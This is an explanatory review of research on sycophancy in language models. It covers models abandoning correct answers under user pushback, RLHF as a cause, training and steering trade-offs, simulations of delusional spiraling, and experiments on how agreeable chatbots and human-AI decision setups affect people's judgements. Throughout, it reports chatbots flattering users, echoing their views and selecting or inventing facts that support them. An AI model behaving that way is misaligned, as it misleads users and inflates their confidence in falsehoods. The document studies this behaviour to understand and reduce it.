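Tran inserted a sentence from documents about the question as outside evidence. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent errors, compared with 2% to 12% for sentences that did not. Sentences without the answer also caused one model to lose up to 70% of its right answers.

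Users sometimes offer an argument as well as an answer. For *Who Flips?* (2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues had seven models answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Whenever a model was right, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, which the same model had written on request in a separate session. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 97.3% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 dropped 23.4%, and Qwen3.5-35B dropped 17.5%. Lengthening the argument from one sentence to ten barely changed the average rate, but telling a model that it had written the argument itself raised that rate by 7.1 percentage points, so models can defer too much even when no user disagrees.

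The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so these rates may overstate the problem in products that use it. They also measured only how often models dropped right answers, so a model that never changed an answer, even a wrong one, would rank first.

How far a model moves towards another opinion can depend on how distant that opinion is from its own. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to place themselves on a seven-point scale in moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, then gave them arguments for other positions. The models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the other position was up to two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away. Distance should have made little difference if the models were simply agreeing with whatever they were told. The pattern did not hold for factual questions, so it doesn't help explain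 why a model drops a right answer about trivia.

### A follow-up or a comparison

Developers often use language models as judges that compare two answers and choose the better one. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, wondered why models are fairly good at this but give way so easily in conversation. They collected questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's argument in two ways. In the first, the argument arrived as a user's follow-up. In the second, the model saw its own answer and the opposing argument side by side in a single prompt and had to choose between them. These are the averages for eight models, partly by our arithmetic:

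| Presentation | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Full argument as a follow-up | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Both arguments side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Only "The answer should be C" as a follow-up | 75.7% | 92.9% |

In the side-by-side comparison, the models dropped fewer right answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones. They became slightly better at telling good arguments from bad, but mostly they switched answers less often.

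Whether this helps depends on how often the model is right when a user disputes its answer. If it is right in 80% of disputes and the same rates hold, about 57% of its final answers would be right after a follow-up and 66% after a comparison. Ignoring the user would keep 80% of them right. If the model is right in only 20% of disputes, the follow-up is better, with about 64% of final answers right compared with 58% after a comparison.

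Chat interfaces could use this finding when a user disputes an answer, by sending the question and both arguments to a fresh session without revealing which argument came from the user. Kim and Khashabi recommend something similar to users who want to correct a model. This is compatible with Tran's result, because Tran's fresh chat contained only the original question, so there was no second argument to compare. One of the eight models, GPT-4o mini, switched more often in the comparison, so developers would have to test the method on each model.

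The blunt message "The answer should be C" changed 84.5% of answers overall, while a formal message with the same letter and no reasoning changed 24.1%. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to the blunt message's casual assertiveness. But tone may not be the whole explanation, because the formal message also included an instruction to take the earlier analysis into account, and a model could easily treat the blunt message as an instruction to change its answer.

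### Does training reward agreement?

The standard explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that this second model scores highly. If raters like answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. In Tran's account of the early evidence, Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy grew with this kind of training and with model size, and Sharma and colleagues (2024) traced it partly to raters' preference for agreement.

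Even a slight preference could have a large effect. In an idealised version of this training:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (odds that raters prefer agreement)^(1/β)

β controls how close the model must stay to its original behaviour, and a smaller β allows more change. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the odds of choosing it are about 1.22 to 1. Ma and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in some of their training runs. At that value, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.22 ten times, a total factor of about 7.4. A model that used to agree half the time would then agree 88% of the time.

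This history suggests that sycophancy is an attempt to win the user's approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this explanation puts too much emphasis on the user. A model constantly revises its answers in light of documents, search results and other text in the conversation, which they call in-context updating. This process is generally useful, but they think it leads to sycophancy when it gives too much weight to a claim the user makes without support.

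One study tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on exam questions that the models could answer correctly. It added a sentence to each question endorsing a wrong answer, and varied the source to which the endorsement was attributed. The models followed all kinds of sources, but they followed experts and textbooks much more often than users. They followed users somewhat more often than an unnamed third party, so the user has some special influence.

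In another version, the user and a more credible source, such as a professor, backed different answers in the same prompt. When models changed their answer, they adopted the credible source's more often than the user's. We would expect this if models weigh the apparent quality of the evidence. However, both suggested answers were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether a credible source with the right answer would keep a model from adopting a user's mistake.

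Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, although separate checks confirmed that the models could use this information.

This is good evidence against the idea that models agree only when there is a user to please. It is weaker evidence against the training explanation, because a habit learned from human ratings could persist when no user is present. Training may well be why models give assertions too much weight. The newer work shows that the problem extends beyond users, which makes it harder to fix.

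### Why suppressing sycophancy can backfire

If yielding and updating are parts of the same process, suppressing one may damage the other. Shapira and colleagues found signs of this when they compared models. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, even though half of the suggestions were correct. Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time.

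Opus 5 could have been more certain of its answers, and so less likely to change them no matter who disagreed. To account for this, the researchers kept the model the same and changed its instructions, adding prompts that warned against deferring to the user and mentioned no other source. Among the four commercial models, the prompts that most reduced deference to users also tended to most reduce updating on reliable sources (a correlation of 0.87).

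They then looked inside two open-weight models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified the 1,000 of its billions of parameters that most supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. On new questions, the edited model gave way to users 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Its other abilities stayed largely intact, and removing 1,000 similar parameters at random had no effect on its sycophancy. But when a reliable source supplied the right answer to a question the model had got wrong, the edited model moved less than half as far towards that answer as the original had, measured in log-odds.

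Shapira and colleagues searched for the parameters that support updating on reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 they found were also among those they had found for sycophancy. When they repeated the sycophancy search with different examples, the overlap was 70% to 85%, which is roughly the most one could expect. The two behaviours therefore share some parameters, but they may differ enough to be separated.

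Ma and colleagues tried to separate them through training. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Some examples rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, and others rewarded accepting evidence. Results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the outcome can vary:

| Training examples | Questions | Change in yielding | Change in updating on a reference note |
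|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | Fact-checking | −32.9 points | −53.7 points |
| Resist pressure | Obscure facts | −41.9 points | +9.6 points |
| Accept evidence | Algebra | +11.7 points | +15.0 points |
| Both | Obscure facts | −46.9 points | +13.5 points |

Training models to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12, at least one measure of updating got worse. Training on examples of both resisting and updating still produced mixed results in seven of the 16. Training to resist pressure made Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least to begin with, yield more on all four datasets.

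The count of nine makes the trade-off look more consistent than it is, because it includes any decline, however small. One of the nine was a fall of three percentage points, or about two questions on that test set. The collapse on fact-checking is far too large to dismiss this way, but the results for obscure facts show that a model can improve on both measures. Developers should therefore measure updating whenever they try to reduce yielding, and should not assume that improving one always worsens the other.

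A more direct approach is activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Ma and colleagues removed from each adjustment the part that updating and yielding had in common. Ten of 36 settings then improved updating without increasing yielding, up from five. They call this a preliminary exploration, and the improvements were small.

### Recording a judgement before the objection

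Developers could instruct a model not to defer to users, but this works unevenly. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, one such instruction reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave way from 57.4% to 21.8%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell only from 51.3% to 48.3%. When the user gave an argument for the wrong answer, Llama still gave way 79.2% of the time.

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, changes when the model assesses its work. Before it receives the user's reply, the model writes a private list of its main claims, the checks that support each one, and the probability that each is true. The method's name comes from a book by Annie Duke, who advises people to write down what they believe before they learn how a decision turned out. When an objection arrives, the model follows these rules:

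| | Vague objection | Specific objection |
|---|---|---|
| Claim rated 50% or higher | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Test the reported problem and revise only if it is real |
| Claim rated below 50% | Ask a question before changing anything | Fix that claim and leave the rest alone |

Bui tested the method on five of Google's Gemini models. The main measure was false reversals, in which a model breaks correct work after mistaken criticism. These are the rates without and with the method for the weakest and strongest models:

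| Task | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4.0 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code changes | 28.4% → 0% | 8.9% → 0% |
| Open-ended questions | 17.3% → 8.3% | 8.5% → 3.6% |
| Very hard academic questions | 70.2% → 14.9% | 7.5% → 6.2% |
| Professional reports | 93.3% → 6.7% | 0% → 6.7% |

Writing the same list after reading the complaint produced very little of the improvement. This suggests that timing matters and that the benefit doesn't come merely from making the model write more. In the judge-advisor design, researchers similarly record a person's first answer before showing them the advice.

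A method that made models ignore all criticism would also eliminate false reversals, so Bui averages the share of correct work a model keeps and the share of real errors it fixes. In the example with 100 questions, the model that never changes its answer and the one that always does would both score 50%, while the third would score 85%. Bui reports that telling models to be more stubborn reduced false reversals only by making them reject valid hints, and that rating individual claims avoided this problem.

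The method looks promising, but its benefits vary. Argon already had few false reversals on the academic questions, so there was little to gain. Its reports got slightly worse, though there were only 20. The largest relative improvements came in code review, where a model can point to tests that the code has passed. On open-ended questions, where there is often less to check, the method roughly halved false reversals. Bui works at Google and tested only Google's models, so results from other developers' models would be useful.

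The list also depends on the model's own probabilities. If the model rates a wrong claim 95% likely, the rules have it keep that claim when a user makes a vague but justified objection, so the method needs confidence estimates that match how often the model is right. Even with a wrong rating, the model would ask the user for details, which is better than giving in or refusing to reconsider. If the doctor typed only that she was sure it was a clot, the model would keep its answer of pneumonia and ask why she thought so. She could then mention the swollen calf.

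## What happens when an agreeable model and a trusting user influence each other?

Suppose a user is 60% sure of a claim and mentions it to a chatbot, which agrees. The user treats this agreement as evidence that doubles the odds, and does the same with the next two replies. The odds rise from 1.5 to 3, then 6, then 12, which is a probability of about 92%. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, the user should still be 60% sure, like the doctor whose diagnosis the model merely repeated.

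Many chatbots probably fall in between. Suppose an honest reply agrees with two-thirds of true claims and one-third of false ones, so that honest agreement doubles the odds. If half of the replies are honest and the other half agree automatically, the chatbot will agree with 83% of true claims and 67% of false ones. Each agreeing reply should then multiply the odds by only 1.25, and three should raise the user's confidence to about 75%.

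Over a long conversation, a small error could grow into a large one, because a user who has become too confident makes firmer claims, which an agreeable model then supports.

### A simulated conversation

Chatbot users sometimes become more and more confident in a false belief as a conversation goes on, which researchers call delusional spiraling. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated the process. Their user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

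1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts, such as a headline about a new study and another about a child's reaction to a flu jab. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it is invented.
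4. The user applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies her odds by 1.5 in whichever direction the reported fact points.

The share of replies that are sycophantic, called π, ranges from 0 to 1. A conversation lasts 100 rounds and counts as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood. To get there from 50%, she must hear 12 more facts for the falsehood than against it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π.

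The first case is a naive user, who assumes that every reply is impartial. If that is true, she almost never spirals. She spirals significantly more often even when only one reply in ten is sycophantic. When all of them are, the rate reaches 50%, because the replies then carry no information and she is equally likely to become certain of either answer.

When π is 0.5, half of the replies follow her stated opinion, and 40% of the other half point to the falsehood. While she is undecided, 45% of all replies point to the falsehood, so on average she moves towards the truth. If she becomes 90% sure of the falsehood, 65% of replies support it. The tipping point is 60% confidence in the falsehood, beyond which the average reply pushes her further into error. When fewer than one reply in six is sycophantic, there is no tipping point, but sycophancy still slows her learning, which leaves more time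 for an unlucky run of replies to mislead her.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) found a similar threshold using different mathematics in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*. Once the feedback in their equations is strong enough, beliefs settle at one of two extremes and become hard to shift.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but the sycophantic chatbot caused more at every value of π above zero. Following the user's opinion therefore adds to the harm done by false information.

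### Misleading someone with true facts

A developer might try to solve this by preventing the chatbot from inventing anything. Chandra and colleagues tested a chatbot that reported only true facts but still picked the one that best supported the user's opinion. Spirals were less common with this chatbot, but their frequency still rose with π.

When the chatbot has two facts to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one supports the falsehood, even though only 40% of all facts do. The naive user goes wrong because she thinks she is seeing a random sample. With ten facts, the chance would be above 99%, so a truthful chatbot could mislead her almost as freely as a lying one. Most real controversies involve far more than ten facts, so the simulation probably understates this problem.

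### What if the user knows about sycophancy?

An informed user knows how the chatbot selects its replies, but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about both vaccines and the chatbot. If nearly all the replies are sycophantic, she notices that they follow whatever she says and discounts them, so her belief about vaccines stays close to 50%.

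An informed user is at more risk when the chatbot is only sometimes sycophantic. When the chatbot invented facts, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot if the chance of a sycophantic reply was between 0.1 and 0.5. Because some replies are informative, the user should let each one shift her belief a little, as in the example where agreement multiplies the odds by 1.25. An unlucky run of replies can still take her to 99% confidence. A chatbot that selected true facts misled informed users more often than one that invented facts, probably because its sycophancy was harder to detect.

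But the informed user's risk is small. Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50% and correctly understands how the evidence reaches her will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. For the informed user, this limit applies to her average rate across all values of π, so the rate can be above 1% at some values only if it is below 1% at others. The limit doesn't apply to the naive user, because she is wrong about how the chatbot works. The title's claim about "ideal Bayesians" is correct, but the alarming rates all depend on the naive user's false assumption about the chatbot.

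In the simulation, teaching users about sycophancy removes most of the danger, but Chandra and colleagues argue that even a very small rate of harm affects many people when a product has a billion users. They also cite experiments in which some people noticed that a chatbot was sycophantic and didn't mind, so real users may not discount its replies as an ideal reasoner would.

### How realistic is the simulation?

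Some of the simulation's simplifications make it too pessimistic. The simulated user starts at 50% confidence in the falsehood, but most people would initially find an outlandish belief very unlikely. If she started at 1%, she would need 23 more facts for the falsehood than against it, instead of 12. Her only source of information is the chatbot, whereas a real user can ask a friend. In the equations of Ghosh and colleagues, strong outside evidence can reverse even an entrenched belief. Other simplifications make the simulation too optimistic. At 60% confidence, the user argues against her own view 40% of the time. Few real people would do this, and a more consistent user would receive more one-sided replies.

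The realistic value of π is also unclear. Chandra and colleagues use tests by Fanous and colleagues to suggest 50% to 70% for leading models. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that models in those tests switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. The 50% to 70% range is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot would support a falsehood.

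Claims about mental illness need evidence beyond the simulation. Journalists use "AI psychosis" for cases in which people became convinced of outlandish things after long chatbot conversations. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, some of which ended in deaths. These cases prompted Chandra and colleagues to build the simulation, but it represents only belief, and they note that many cases also involve other symptoms, such as withdrawal from friends and family. Being 99% sure of something false isn't enough for a diagnosis, and a collection of cases can't show how many of these people would have become ill without a chatbot. The simulation makes it plausible that sycophancy can strengthen a false belief in someone who reasons well, but it doesn't show how often sycophancy causes or worsens an illness.

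### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths studied how a chatbot can also mislead people by drawing its examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the world. Suppose 100 users each think that explanation A is 60% likely and explanation B is 40% likely. Sixty of them propose A to a chatbot and 40 propose B, and the chatbot gives each user examples that fit their proposal. If they treat these examples as independent evidence, about 60 will end up nearly certain of A and 40 nearly certain of B. The average belief in A is still 60%, so the group has learned nothing, even though almost everyone in it feels sure. All 100 would have moved towards the right answer if the chatbot had drawn its examples from the world.

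They tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was simply that all three numbers were even. Many people's first guess in such puzzles is narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". Participants stated a guess, rated its likelihood from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. They did this for three rounds. All the groups had the same task, but the chatbot's instructions differed:

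| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on what to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking, and 11.8% found the rule.

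The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. Participants became slightly more confident after seeing sequences like 8, 10, 12, even though such a sequence fits both "goes up by two" and "all even" and so can't be used to distinguish between them. Most people in every group were wrong, so losing confidence was the better response.

The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The difference in discovery between participants whose sequences fitted their guess and those whose sequences contradicted it could easily be due to chance. The gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is too large to be easily explained by chance, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. In the group with random sequences, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted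 their guess, so the size of the drop in confidence is uncertain.

Unlike in Wason's original puzzle, participants also couldn't propose their own sequences. Someone using a real chatbot can ask for a counterexample, but Wason's participants rarely looked for one and mostly proposed sequences that fitted their guesses.

### Learning an AI's bias

An AI can also distort people's judgement without agreeing with them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

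The model amplified the bias because the human answers were so inconsistent. If a model can find no pattern in its training answers except that 53% of them are "sad", its best strategy is to answer "sad" every time. Tests confirmed this explanation. A model trained on random answers with a three-point bias answered "sad" every time, but a model trained on accurate answers with the same bias did not amplify it.

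New participants then judged 300 sets of faces. They gave their own answer to each set before they saw the model's, so they couldn't copy it. Even so, the share they called "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the model's, the share didn't change significantly.

The label on the advice mattered too. Participants who saw the model's answers but attributed them to a person reached 55.3%, and those who saw human answers but attributed them to an AI reached 54.6%.

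In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised people's own average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and to 5.0 in a follow-up where participants saw only that algorithm. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally strong.

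Glickman and Sharot also showed people pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which depicted white men. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

These experiments are good evidence that people can learn an AI's bias. They also complicate the idea of independent judgement, because a doctor who records her diagnosis before seeing the model's may still have absorbed its bias while using it with earlier patients. But the experiments covered only one pass of the feedback loop in the title, since the researchers never retrained the model on the participants whose judgement had shifted. They also didn't test whether the shift lasted.

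### What sycophantic chatbots do to opinions

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people talk to chatbots that agree with them. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three such experiments with 3,285 participants. In the first, people discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their views, challenged them or had no special instructions, while a control group talked about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). Across the experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, and disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. People thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased.

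*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on personal conflicts. After one interaction with a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. In a 2025 preprint of the same work, the effect on feeling in the right was about half as large when people discussed a real conflict of their own as when they read a scenario. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that telling participants a reply came from an AI did not protect them.

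Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic models with ones that did not take the user's side, so some of the difference they found could come from the second kind making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this better by using separate neutral and challenging chatbots. To find out whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one, researchers also need a group that makes the same decisions without AI.

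*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a group, and its results are the main evidence against general alarm. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

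The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, reducing the gap between their choices by about a fifth (0.22 standard deviations). It also made answers more accurate in tasks with a right answer. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as when people decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that an ordinary sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

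A likely explanation is that 38% of the ordinary chatbot's considerations still went against the user's leaning, and these may have been new to people. In the number puzzle, by contrast, the sequences often gave participants no reason to doubt their guess. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues also found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. The strongest evidence that sycophancy distorts opinions therefore comes from chatbots that researchers made especially agreeable.

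The effect on confidence is more worrying. The ordinary chatbot made people more certain as well as more accurate. The more sycophantic one raised certainty further but improved accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not always statistically significant.

In several of these studies, the chatbot's selection of facts mattered more than its praise. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while validation made the chats enjoyable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to ranked-choice voting, also found that biased information had a strong effect and sycophancy a smaller one. These results fit the simulation in which a chatbot misleads users with true facts. Making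 a chatbot sound less flattering therefore might not help much if it keeps selecting facts in the same way.

### From simulations to people

Experiments show that agreeable chatbots can raise people's certainty within minutes, that examples fitted to a wrong guess can keep people confident in it, and that people can learn an AI's bias. The climb to 99% confidence, the tipping point, the informed user's remaining risk and the escape through outside evidence come only from mathematical models. The experimental conversations were also far shorter than the 100 simulated rounds. Cheng and colleagues' live chats lasted eight rounds, and Conlon and Schwardmann's averaged about nine messages.

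To observe how the user and the model influence each other, researchers would need to record the user's belief and the model's position after every turn of a long conversation. They would also need a comparison group whose chatbot ignores the user's stated opinion, since people may become more certain just by discussing something for an hour.

Users can check how much a chatbot's agreement is worth. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting several conversations, each leaning slightly in a different direction. Conlon and Schwardmann did something similar with standard opening messages, and found that their ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the view the message leaned towards. If a chatbot supports a claim in one conversation and its opposite in another, the user who started at 60% should stay at 60%.

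## Should people decide before they see the AI's answer?

Agreement between a doctor and a model is worth most when neither knew the other's answer. A hospital can control this to some extent by choosing who answers first and who sees what:

| Arrangement | Steps |
|---|---|
| Advice first | The doctor sees the model's diagnosis along with the patient's record, then gives her own |
| Answer first | The doctor records a diagnosis, sees the model's, then keeps or changes hers |
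| Independent | The doctor and the model each record a diagnosis, and a fixed rule combines them |

Advice-first and answer-first arrangements are both forms of AI-as-advisor, because the doctor has the last word. In an independent arrangement, the rule has it.

### Does seeing the advice first distort people's answers?

The usual argument for answering first is based on anchoring, people's tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number they saw at the start. Suppose a doctor working alone would put the chance of a clot at 40%, and the model's estimate is 70%. If she sees the model's estimate first, she may start from 70%, adjust downwards and stop at 60%. If she has already written 40%, she may adjust upwards and stop at 50%. The same evidence can therefore lead her to different answers, depending on whether she sees the model's estimate before writing her own.

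*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) tested this with 531 people recruited online. Participants read short descriptions of offenders in Pennsylvania and predicted who would be arrested again within three years. After 14 practice cases, they assessed 25 offenders with help from a statistical tool that was correct about 66% of the time. For each offender, they gave a probability and a yes-or-no prediction. About half of them saw the tool's estimate alongside the description, while the rest answered before seeing it and could then revise.

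| | Advice first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between final estimate and tool's estimate | 16.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Yes-or-no predictions that matched the tool's | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Yes-or-no predictions that were correct | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Estimates that people said they had revised because of the tool | 35.7% | 58.9% |

People who saw the tool's estimate first ended up further from it than people who answered before seeing it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had anchored on it. The tool did influence them, since they ended up closer to its estimate than the other group had been before seeing it (18.8 points away). But it had more influence on people who had already answered. On average, they moved 37% of the way towards the tool's estimate, so someone who had written 40% and then saw 70% would have moved to about 51%.

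Fogliato and colleagues had not expected this, and their explanations are guesses. People who answered first may have felt free to accept the tool's answer, while the others may have wanted to show they weren't just copying it. Answering first also lets people notice how often the tool agrees with them, which could make them trust it more, but the two groups reported similar levels of trust.

One experiment isn't enough to dismiss anchoring, which earlier research has found even in judges' decisions. Participants spent a median of 10 seconds on each assessment, and people who read so quickly may not behave like a doctor with a patient. Fogliato and colleagues also cite an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) on similar predictions, in which people who answered first were more accurate. Still, Fogliato and colleagues' own result casts some doubt on the assumption that writing down an answer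 makes people hold on to it.

The tool was more accurate than either group, so moving towards its answers was not necessarily a mistake. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data by comparing each group with an ideal decision-maker who had the same information. People who answered first came closer to relying on the tool the right amount, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. Answering first may therefore change how much advice people take without helping them tell good advice from bad.

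### The hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree avoids this problem because nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI answer the same question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also works without the AI's advice, breaks the tie. In the case of the breathless patient, one doctor records a clot, the model's output is pneumonia, and another doctor decides between them. The model also can't echo the doctor, because it produces its answer before anyone types an opinion.

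*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had seen the AI's advice (AI-as-advisor) in 10 existing datasets. These contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people about skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, news headlines, reviews and rearrests. To work out what the tree would have decided, the researchers took answers that people had given without AI and paired each person with every other person who had judged the same case.

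The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27. In four of the datasets, the gain was too uncertain to rule out no difference, but the overall result is convincing.

The tree also did better than people who had answered before they saw the advice. It beat them by 5.8 points in the rearrest experiment, from which Berger and colleagues used only the answer-first group, and by 4.6 points in the deepfake data, where people also answered first. So keeping the judgements separate until the end has a benefit that people don't get just by recording an answer first.

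The evidence is weaker when the AI explains its advice. Berger and colleagues made 16 such comparisons, using another 50,390 decisions. They report that the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. But in three of the 11, people had seen an explanation without the AI's answer, so they had no recommendation to follow. Of the other eight, only the comparison with dermatologists had a 95% interval that excluded zero. In that comparison, the tree was about three points more accurate, while adding explanations to ordinary advice had not improved accuracy.

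All three defeats came from an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Working alone, they were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The tree relies on people to break ties, so it can't do well when their judgement is little better than chance.

### Hits and false alarms

Berger and colleagues applied signal detection theory to explain why advised people did worse. Psychologists use this theory to study how people tell a signal from noise, and here the signal is that the AI is right. The analysis counts only cases in which the person and the AI disagree, as do the reliance scores of Schemmer and colleagues.

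The hit rate (relative AI reliance) is how often people adopt the AI's opposing answer when it is right. The false-alarm rate (100% minus relative self-reliance) is how often they adopt it when it is wrong. Across the 10 datasets, the hit rate was 34% and the false-alarm rate was 20%. Some datasets contained no first answers from the people who saw advice, so Berger and colleagues estimated the rates for those datasets by comparing these people with a group that had no AI.

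Two numbers summarise these rates:

discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. It is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. It is about −0.41 for 34% and −0.84 for 20%. Discrimination is therefore −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43, and bias is ½ × (0.41 + 0.84), or about 0.63.

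A discrimination of zero would mean that someone couldn't tell good advice from bad at all, so 0.43 is poor. The positive bias means people usually kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. These are separate weaknesses, like the two losses that Guo and colleagues measure, and a doctor who simply accepted more advice would also accept more bad advice.

The tiebreakers in the tree sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. The same formulas give them a discrimination of about 0.48, barely higher than that of advised people, but a bias of −0.31. The tree's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from tiebreakers siding with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

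This suggests that some organisations could get much of the benefit without a tiebreaker, by persuading people to accept more advice. Berger and colleagues conclude this about the fake hotel reviews, where people could have matched or beaten the tree just by taking more advice. Taking more advice would not have worked for book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. To match the tree there, people would have had to become much better at telling good advice from bad.

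### A worked example

Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, we can multiply these probabilities to find how often each combination occurs. The table then shows how many of those cases end in a correct decision:

| Before anyone resolves a disagreement | Share of cases | AI-as-advisor | Tree, independent errors | Tree, observed tiebreakers |
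|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 0.14 | 0.14 × 0.80 = 0.112 | 0.14 × 0.70 = 0.098 | 0.14 × 0.47 = 0.066 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 0.24 | 0.24 × 0.34 = 0.082 | 0.24 × 0.70 = 0.168 | 0.24 × 0.71 = 0.170 |
| Both wrong | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total correct | | 0.754 | 0.826 | 0.796 |

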